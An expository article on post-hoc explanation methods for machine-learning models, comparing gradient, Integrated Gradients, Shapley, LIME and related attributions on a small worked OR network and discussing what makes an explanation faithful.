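# Explanation methods as functions of a model, and what makes an explanation faithful

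## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

A post-hoc explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an account of why it produced a given output. For an image classifier, the account is usually a heat map over the pixels. For a model that scores loan applications, it might be a list of the applicant's details with a number beside each. Many of the common methods date from the 2010s, when neural networks became accurate enough for wide use and far too large for anyone to understand by inspection.

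A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers, such as pixel intensities, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to every result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the network as a single nested formula. The formula describes the network completely, but it can contain millions of weights, and a person who knows every one of them still doesn't know which parts of an image mattered.

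A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An explanation concerns one of these numbers, called the score. It matters whether the score is a logit or a probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise only because the logit for "cat" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits for that reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Below, f(x) is the score of one class for the input x, and x1, x2, ... are the input's features.

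Explanations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's overall logic. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature may matter a great deal across all inputs but play no part in a particular prediction, or the reverse. The methods described here are all local. Most return an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance to the score. An attribution over pixels, displayed as an image, is called a saliency map.

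Some researchers think post-hoc explanation is a mistake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models that are readable from the start, and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. She also proposes a rule, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates, that deployers should not use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. This would probably rule out nearly all opaque models for such decisions. The usual reply is that many of the most accurate models aren't readable and people use them anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues also give a case where a post-hoc explanation revealed a flaw that wasn't visible in the accuracy figures. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and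 "Atheism" scored 94% on held-out data, but the explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The case shows why people want these tools for the models they already have, though it doesn't refute Rudin, since a readable model would have exposed the same flaw.

### A network small enough to check by hand

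With a real network nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it helps to have a toy where everything is in view:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The network has one ReLU unit. If x1 and x2 are both 0, the unit receives 1 and outputs 1, so the score is 0. If either is 1, the unit receives zero or less and outputs 0, so the score is 1. The network therefore computes "x1 or x2" on inputs of 0 and 1. The third feature has no effect. The design extends a one-variable example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used to show a weakness of gradients.

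At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 1. Either x1 or x2 alone would have been enough, so neither was necessary, and x3 is irrelevant. This describes the situation completely, but an attribution has to express it in three numbers.

### Methods that use slopes

The **gradient** is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per feature. Each measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it from linear models, where the size of a feature's coefficient is a natural measure of its importance. Near any one image, a deep network is approximately a linear function whose coefficients are the entries of the gradient. Their saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, or backpropagation, which applies the chain rule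 layer by layer from the score back to the input.

For the OR network at (1, 1, 1), the ReLU unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0. The output stays 0 if any feature changes slightly, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). This flatness is usually called saturation. The gradient is correct that no tiny change affects the score, but it does little to explain why the score is 1 rather than 0, because it gives x1 the same number as the irrelevant x3.

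**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this is coefficient times value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a feature with value 0 always scores 0. If black is encoded as 0, a map for a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. They also warn that the maps may look sharper because of edges in the photograph, not because of the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the product can address saturation. It can't do so where the gradient is exactly zero, so the result for the OR network is again (0, 0, 0).

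**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) also requires the signal arriving from the layer above to be positive, and sets it to zero otherwise. This is meant to exclude units that lower the activation under study, and it produces sharper images. The resulting numbers are harder to describe, but they are roughly the part of the slope that reaches the input through units with a positive influence on the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a true gradient.

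The OR network subtracts its ReLU unit, so the signal arriving at the unit is always −1, and guided backpropagation blocks it. Guided backpropagation therefore returns (0, 0, 0) at both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), although at (0, 0, 0) the score responds to both features and the real gradient is (1, 1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a similar network, in which a feature always gets zero although the output depends on it.

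**Grad-CAM** needs a convolutional network, the standard design for images. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image and produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every map, and average it within each map to get one weight per map. They then add up the maps using those weights and discard negative totals:

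aₖ = average over cells of ∂f/∂Aₖ, then heat map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The result shows which regions contain patterns that, on average, raise the score. It is coarse, a 14 by 14 grid in the Grad-CAM paper's networks, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the OR network, which has no convolutional layer.

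**SmoothGrad** starts from the observation that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. A slope that unstable says little, they reasoned, so they add random noise to the input many times and average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

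SmoothGrad averages the gradient, ∇f, over noisy copies of the input, which gives the average slope in a neighbourhood of the input. Smilkov et al. (2017) found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples changed little. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth.

In the OR network, the gradient is non-zero only where x1 + x2 is below 1. At (1, 1, 1) that sum is 2, so a noisy sample has a non-zero gradient only if the noise lowers the sum by more than 1. With σ = 0.2 this happens in about one of every 5,000 samples, so the average over 50 samples is almost always (0, 0, 0). With σ = 1 it happens in about 24% of samples, and SmoothGrad returns roughly (0.24, 0.24, 0).

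### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Explaining why the score is 1 raises the question of what to compare it with. A baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image, and choosing a different baseline can change the explanation. For the OR network, we use the baseline (0, 0, 0), where the score is 0.

**Integrated Gradients**, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and collects the gradient all the way along:

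IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

A feature's attribution is its change from the baseline b to the input x, multiplied by the average slope of f with respect to that feature along the path. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of it. The exact attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

On the OR network the route consists of the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1.

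- At each point x1 + x2 = 2α, so the ReLU unit receives 1 − 2α.
- While α is below 1/2 that number is positive, and f = 1 − (1 − x1 − x2) = x1 + x2. The slopes are 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3.
- Once α passes 1/2 the unit outputs 0, and every slope is 0.
- The integral for x1 is therefore 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. Each feature travels a distance of 1, so x1 gets 1/2. The same sum gives x2 1/2, and x3 gets 0.

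The attribution is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which sums to 1 − 0, as it should. The gradient at the endpoint reflects none of this because the score rose only in the first half of the path.

**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among players. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

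φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The factorials look forbidding, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent recipe. Put the features in a random order, switch them on one at a time, credit each with the change in score at the moment it comes on, and average over all orders. For the OR network, switching a feature on means moving it from 0 to 1, and there are six orders:

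| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 is turned on first gets all the credit, and each comes first in half the orders. The computation needed for this averaging grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000 factorial possible orders, so software has to sample or approximate.

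*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected score given the values of the features in S. The table above instead used 0 for each absent feature. The two definitions can give different numbers for the same model.

### Fitting a simpler model

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the weights or gradients. It cuts the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes many altered copies with some parts removed (a removed patch becomes grey). It runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a small linear model g to the results, where z′ records with ones and zeros which parts the altered input z still has:

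choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts g may use. The explanation is the coefficients of g, which measure what each part contributes in the best simple imitation of the model near that input. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no good imitation, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but one can measure the misfit and report it.

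The OR network has only eight on/off combinations, so g can be fitted to all of them. Suppose g can have a constant term and use all three features, and a copy with k features switched off has weight exp(−k/σ²), where σ now sets the width of the neighbourhood. For σ = 1 the coefficients are about (0.27, 0.27, 0). As σ grows they approach (1/2, 1/2, 0), and as it shrinks they approach (0, 0, 0), because switching off any single feature leaves the score at 1. In the large-σ limit the constant term is 1/4, so g gives 1.25 at the input being explained, where the true score is 1.

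Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of regression returns exact Shapley values with a specific choice of weights and no complexity penalty. They call the method Kernel SHAP. With absent features set to 0, it gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) on the OR network, and the surplus disappears.

### One input, several answers

For the same network and input, the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation all give (0, 0, 0), while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2, 0). SmoothGrad and LIME give values in between, which depend on a width that the user picks.

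The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share properties that leave (1/2, 1/2, 0) as the only possible result on this input. Both satisfy completeness, give zero to any feature that doesn't affect the function, and give equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. When the features have different values, the two methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature, because the function stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

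Several of these researchers hoped to settle the choice of attribution method by listing axioms that any good attribution should satisfy and proving that only one method satisfies them all. The proofs haven't settled it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and supplies new proofs from different sets of axioms. Lundberg and Lee have a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values, but Sundararajan and Najmi object that it leaves open how to define v(S), and that different definitions give very different attributions. Wang and colleagues trace the underlying problem to having one prediction but as many unknowns as features, so that infinitely many attributions add up correctly, and they note that satisfying the axioms doesn't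 guarantee a meaningful explanation.

Each method computes the quantity in its own formula, whether that is a local slope, an average slope along a line or a coefficient in a model that imitates the network. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents how the network arrived at its score, but the formulas alone don't establish this. A reader can judge faithfulness for the OR network by looking at the single line that defines it. This isn't possible for an image classifier, and nothing so far shows which of the competing maps is right.

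## How is an explanation method a function, and what do its parameters decide?

The methods applied to the OR network returned several different attributions for one input. Part of the spread came from the formulas, and part from settings, such as the width of the noise, that the user had to pick. Writing an explanation method as a function keeps the two apart:

E : models × parameters → explanations

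An explanation method E takes a model M and user-supplied explanation parameters λ, and returns an explanation E(M, λ). M is the trained network, including its architecture and learned weights, and λ is everything else the method needs. The set of objects that E can return is its explanation space.

Explanation methods differ in the models they accept. LIME works on any model the user can run, including a decision tree or a program that someone else hosts. The gradient method needs the model's derivatives, and Grad-CAM needs a model with a convolutional layer.

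The parameters λ always include the input x and the score to explain. Others often appear only in the code, such as the number of samples or the colour that replaces a removed patch. LIME and SmoothGrad draw random numbers, so they can return a slightly different explanation on every run. A function has to return one output per input, so λ also includes the random seed. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) handles randomised methods by considering one seed at a time.

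The explanation space limits what a method can express. A rule can express that either x1 or x2 would have been enough for the OR network, but a list of three numbers can't. Dasgupta and colleagues include anchors in their catalogue of methods. An anchor is a set of ranges for some of the features within which the model should nearly always predict the same label. For on/off inputs, "x1 = 1" and "x2 = 1" are both perfect anchors for the OR network at (1, 1, 1), so the method has to pick one. The catalogue also includes counterfactual explanations, which return the closest input that gets a different label.

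The explanation space can also be a set of masks. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) search for the smallest region of an image whose deletion sharply lowers the model's score.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Parameters besides the input and the score | Explanation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives | None | One number per feature |
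| Gradient times input | Derivatives | None, but the encoding decides which value counts as 0 | One number per feature |
| Guided backpropagation | Access to every ReLU unit | None | One number per feature |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and derivatives | The layer | A coarse grid of non-negative numbers |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | Noise width, number of samples, seed | One number per feature |
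| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | Baseline, number of steps | One number per feature |
| Shapley values | Outputs | The definition of v(S), number of sampled orders, seed | One number per feature |
| LIME | Outputs | Division into parts, replacement value, neighbourhood width, cap on parts, number of samples, seed | Linear models over the parts |
| Learned mask | Outputs and derivatives | Type of deletion, penalties on the mask, starting mask | A number from 0 to 1 per pixel |
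| Anchor | Outputs | Distribution of inputs, required precision | Boxes in the input space |
| Counterfactual | Outputs | A measure of distance | Inputs |

### Published versions of the function

Researchers write this function in several ways, which differ mostly in what they treat as an argument and what they hold fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues write an attribution as A_F(x, x′), with the network F as a subscript and the input x and baseline x′ as arguments. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) uses the notation E(h) for a model h, so E maps models to explanations and the settings stay implicit.

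Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define an explaining function g(x, y), specific to one model, that takes an input and the model's label for it. They call g valid if the model's label can be recovered from the explanation alone. They prove that, for two-class models, a valid g is also complete, meaning that no information in the input that is nearly independent of the explanation can predict the label well. But because g takes the label as an argument, the function g(x, y) = y, which only repeats the label, is valid and therefore complete.

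Dasgupta and colleagues pair a classifier f with an explanation function e(x) that takes only the input. This is enough to check whether inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. But e is tied to one model, so it can't describe how an explanation changes when only the model changes. E(M, λ) takes the model as its first argument, and the randomisation tests described later change M while keeping λ fixed.

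Fong and Vedaldi's version differs in its output. For them an explanation is a "meta-predictor", a rule that predicts how the model responds to inputs. "The model answers 'robin' exactly when the image shows a robin" is such a rule, and so is "rotating the image doesn't change the answer". Either can be wrong, and its faithfulness is its expected prediction error over some distribution of inputs. A local explanation is a rule Q(x; f, x₀) that predicts the score near the particular input x₀. The gradient becomes one when it is part of a linear approximation:

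Q(x; f, x₀) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

The gradient of the OR network is zero at (1, 1, 1), so Q predicts a score of 1 everywhere. That prediction is right at (1, 0, 1) and wrong at (0, 0, 1). The attribution (0, 0, 0) by itself was neither right nor wrong, because nobody had specified what to predict from the zeros.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, make the same distinction in different terms. They split an explanation into evidence, which a procedure extracts from the model, the input and the prediction, and an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to the evidence. For example, gradient values are evidence, and the claim that the pixels with large values are the ones the network relied on is an interpretation, which Rizzo and colleagues treat as a hypothesis that needs testing. Most of the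 methods in the table compute evidence, and the person looking at the picture supplies the interpretation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines a method's score by how well it helps such a person predict the model's output. The person first studies inputs, predictions and explanations, and the score is the gain in accuracy over people who had no explanations.

### Does the method see the network or only its function?

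Different networks can compute the same function, and E could return different explanations for them because it receives the network itself. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. They argue that dividing credit for an output among the inputs doesn't involve the network's wiring. They also argue that attributions shouldn't vary just because training arrived at different weights for the same function, for example from different random starting values.

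The gradient satisfies the axiom, because a derivative is a property of the function, and the chain rule guarantees that backpropagation reaches the same derivative through any wiring. One exception is the exact corner of a ReLU, where no derivative exists and software has to adopt a convention. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), replace slopes with finite differences and pass those back layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the chain rule fails for finite differences, but the inequality they print to show it is actually an equality, since the middle terms cancel. Their counterexample doesn't depend on it. The networks

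ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

have equal outputs everywhere, yet at (3, 1) DeepLIFT and LRP each give the two networks different attributions. Integrated Gradients, with baseline (0, 0), gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Guided backpropagation also violates the axiom, and the OR network is enough to show it. Compare these two networks:

- First network: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
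- Second network: ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Both networks output x1 + x2 when that sum is between 0 and 1, and both output 1 when it is above 1, so they agree on all non-negative inputs. (They differ when the sum is negative, but subtracting a third unit, ReLU(−x1 − x2), from the second network removes the difference without changing the calculation below.) At (0.3, 0.3, 1), both have a score of 0.6 and a gradient of (1, 1, 0).

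- The first network subtracts its only ReLU unit, so the signal arriving there on the backward pass is −1. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals and returns (0, 0, 0).
- The second network adds its first unit, which is active at this input, so a signal of +1 passes through. The other unit is inactive and contributes nothing. Guided backpropagation returns (1, 1, 0).

So x1 gets 0 in one network and 1 in the other, although both networks give the same output for every non-negative input.

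Whether violating implementation invariance is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a model does, meaning the properties of its input-output map, from how its internal mechanism does it. A method that satisfies implementation invariance can only explain what the model does. Someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its score has a reason to want different explanations for different mechanisms. But guided backpropagation's value of 0 for x1 in the first network is wrong about both the function and the mechanism. Raising x1 from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, and the effect travels through the network's only unit.

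Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy the axiom. LIME also satisfies it because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Grad-CAM uses a hidden layer, which can differ between equivalent networks, so it may produce different maps for them.

### Baselines and deletions

Integrated Gradients gave (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the OR network at (1, 1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0, 0). With the baseline (1, 0, 0) it gives (0, 0, 0). The first feature is 1 at both ends of the path, so its attribution is 0 whatever its slope. Along the path, x1 + x2 equals 1 + α, which exceeds 1 everywhere after the starting point, so every slope is 0 there and the other two attributions are also 0.

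Both results satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. That difference is 1 when the baseline is (0, 0, 0), and 0 when the baseline is (1, 0, 0), where the score is already 1. Changing the baseline changes the question being answered from "why is the score 1 rather than 0?" to "what did x2 and x3 add once x1 was on?"

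Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the score at the baseline is near zero, which would exclude (1, 0, 0). This check doesn't settle the attribution, because if features can be negative, the baseline (1, −1, 0) also has a score of 0, and Integrated Gradients then returns (0, 1, 0), giving all the credit to x2. They also require the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and an attribution that used this picture as the baseline would partly reflect the picture itself.

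However, no calculation establishes that a signal is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that a black image and an image of pure noise both contain no objects, and they lean towards black partly because it may produce cleaner visualizations. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a black pixel always gets 0 against a black baseline. The method therefore can't highlight the black ball, which gradient times input couldn't highlight either.

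Methods that delete features require a similar choice. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what it means to vary the input. They object to the plain gradient because, for a linear classifier, it is the same list of coefficients for every image and so can't indicate what matters in a particular image. If deletion means multiplying each pixel by a mask value between 0 and 1, the relevant slope is the derivative with respect to the mask. When all mask values are 1, this derivative equals the gradient times the input, which depends on the image.

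For their own method, Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing a region with a constant colour, adding noise, and blurring. Without further constraints, the search for a small mask often changed the prediction without removing the object. In one image the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp artificial shapes in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to delete. Constant colours and noise caused more of this than blur, because they create hard edges more easily. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by shifting the mask by small random amounts and forcing it to be smooth. Those fixes have settings too, which also belong in λ.

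The explanation also depends on the goal of the search, even when the kind of deletion is fixed. Fong and Vedaldi describe a deletion game, which looks for the smallest set of features whose removal destroys the score, and a preservation game, which looks for the smallest set that is enough to keep the score high. Suppose deletion in the OR network means setting a feature to 0. At (1, 1, 1) the deletion game returns {x1, x2}, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The preservation game returns {x1} or {x2}, since either one keeps the score high. If it returned {x1}, someone who saw only the highlighted feature and didn't know which game was used could easily conclude that x2 had no influence.

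### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

Shapley values depend on how v(S) handles the features outside S. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main definitions of v(S). The interventional version fixes the features in S and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated to those in S. The conditional version, which the paper calls observational, draws the others only from cases that match the values of the features in S.

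The definitions are equivalent when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when they are not. For example, let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1, so that it never uses x2. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data, each feature averages 0, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
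| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional definitions differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the interventional definition, x1 still averages 0, but under the conditional one it equals 1, because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional Shapley values of (1, 0) and conditional values of (1/2, 1/2), so the conditional definition gives half the credit to x2, which the model ignores.

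Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue that the right way to drop a feature is to use the interventional definition rather than the conditional one. They reason from the theory of causation, which separates observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, and a user can set a model's inputs to anything. Sundararajan and Najmi made a related objection, that a feature with no effect on the function should get zero attribution. SHAP's theory uses conditional expectations but, as Chen and colleagues point out, Lundberg and Lee approximated them in practice with interventional ones.

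The objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur in the data. To find v(S) for x2 alone, it uses pairs such as (−1, 1). *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists these off-distribution inputs as an important difference between the definitions. These inputs cause no problem for f = x1. But the models x1, x2 and 2x1 − x2 all make the same predictions on this data, and training could produce any of them. Their interventional values at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), which differ only because the models behave differently on inputs that never occur. The conditional values are (1/2, 1/2) for all three.

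This can be used to argue for or against conditional values. If only real inputs matter, the three models are the same and should get the same explanation. If the aim is to find out which features a model uses, conditional values fail because they are the same for a model that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each side. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features one at a time to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence, because in this model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its average, so the interventional ranking was almost bound to do better.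 Their stronger argument is that a rejected applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, and altering a feature that the model ignores will not change it.

In their other example, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, which suits a biologist who cares about the genes rather than one particular regression. They also fitted a model to mortality data without body mass index, and the conditional values still gave body mass index some credit. They suggest that this could help reveal when a model depends on a forbidden feature through its correlates.

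*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing and notes that conditional values require estimates of how the features depend on one another, which are hard to obtain. The interventional version seems a better fit for questions about faithfulness to a model, and Chen and colleagues also think it is the better fit for most uses of explanation methods. However, its dependence on inputs that never occur is a serious weakness.

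The dispute also shows why λ needs to be explicit. Conditional values depend on the distribution of the data, which is not part of M. Oh and Jin write that an explanation comes from the model alone, so it needs outside premises to support claims about how the world works. But conditional values also come from the data, so a high value may reflect a correlation in the world and reveal nothing about what the network computes.

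### Two accounts that cover many methods

Two groups have tried to replace the long list of methods with a short list of choices. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) covers 26 methods that simulate removing features. It describes each by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. For example, LIME, Fong and Vedaldi's method and SHAP all explain the model's score but differ in the other two choices. LIME, as applied to images, greys out patches and summarises with the coefficients of a linear fit. Fong and Vedaldi's method blurs pixels and summarises with a small mask. SHAP averages over the values of the missing features and summarises with Shapley values.

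The choices are largely independent, so one could combine LIME's grey patches with SHAP's summary and get a method that has no name. Separating the choices also makes it easier to see where two methods disagree. For example, conditional and interventional Shapley values differ in how they remove features, whereas the deletion and preservation games differ in the summary. The plain gradient doesn't remove features, so this account doesn't cover it.

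Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, do cover gradients. They show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss function, which measures the misfit. For the gradient methods, the loss compares slopes:

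choose w to minimise the average of ‖∇f(z) − w‖² over points z in the neighbourhood

The best w is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. If the points z are the input plus random noise, w is the SmoothGrad attribution, and as the noise shrinks to zero, w becomes the plain gradient. If the points are spread evenly along the straight line from the baseline to the input, w is the average gradient that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. LIME and Kernel SHAP compare outputs instead of gradients, on copies of the input with some features switched off.

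Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. When the network is more complicated than the simple models available, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. The OR network makes this concrete. Near (1, 1, 1) the constant model g = 1 fits perfectly, but at (0, 0, 0) it is off by 1. A better linear model can't remove the problem. Leaving x3 aside, any linear g satisfies

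g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) = 0

For the OR network, the same sum is 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The errors at the four points must therefore account for a difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. LIME with a very wide neighbourhood achieves this minimum, which is why its prediction at (1, 1, 1) was 1.25 instead of 1.

Given the theorem, anyone who calls a simple approximation faithful must say in which neighbourhood. A user who knows which inputs matter can still choose the neighbourhood to match, and then one method may clearly fit better than another. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM aren't among the eight methods, so the framework has no corresponding neighbourhood in which to judge them.

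Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list more choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. They say that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is true of Integrated Gradients with two different baselines, but it goes too far as a general view, because the zero that guided backpropagation gives x1 at (0.3, 0.3, 1) describes the network poorly under any sensible preference.

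### How much do the choices matter in practice?

In *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the common settings of several attribution methods on image classifiers and found that many of the methods were highly sensitive to them. Changing only the random seed could produce a visibly different map. The average quality scores that papers usually report barely changed, but a person who wants to understand one decision sees only one map, and that map can change a lot. They also found that explanations were more stable for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the pixels, so part of the instability comes from the model.

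In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on the same predictions, using tables, text and images. Among other things, they measured how many top features two explanations shared and how well their rankings agreed. The methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 from this study, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This figure is second-hand, and a single median doesn't show whether agreement differed between tables, text and images. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed people who use these tools at work and found that they resolved disagreements between methods with ad hoc rules of thumb.

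Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. The gradient and Integrated Gradients disagree about the OR network at (1, 1, 1), though each gives the correct value of the quantity it computes. But such disagreement does mean that we can't read whichever map the software produces as "what the model looked at", as people often do.

### Which question about the class?

The score to explain is also a parameter, and users often leave it at its default, the score of the predicted class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that this default often doesn't answer the question people have. They sort questions by whether they are pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern single classes, as in those examples, or groups of classes ("why dog?" or "why car and not truck?").

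Here, a contrastive question replaces the score of one class with the difference between the scores of two classes. Suppose x1 stands for general dog features and x2 for blue eyes. Let the logit for "husky" be x1 + x2 and the logit for "shih-tzu" be x1. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1) for the "husky" logit alone, which is the pointwise explanation, and (0, 1) for the difference, which is the contrastive one. The dog features get no contrastive attribution because they add equally to both logits. Both attributions are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong about x1.

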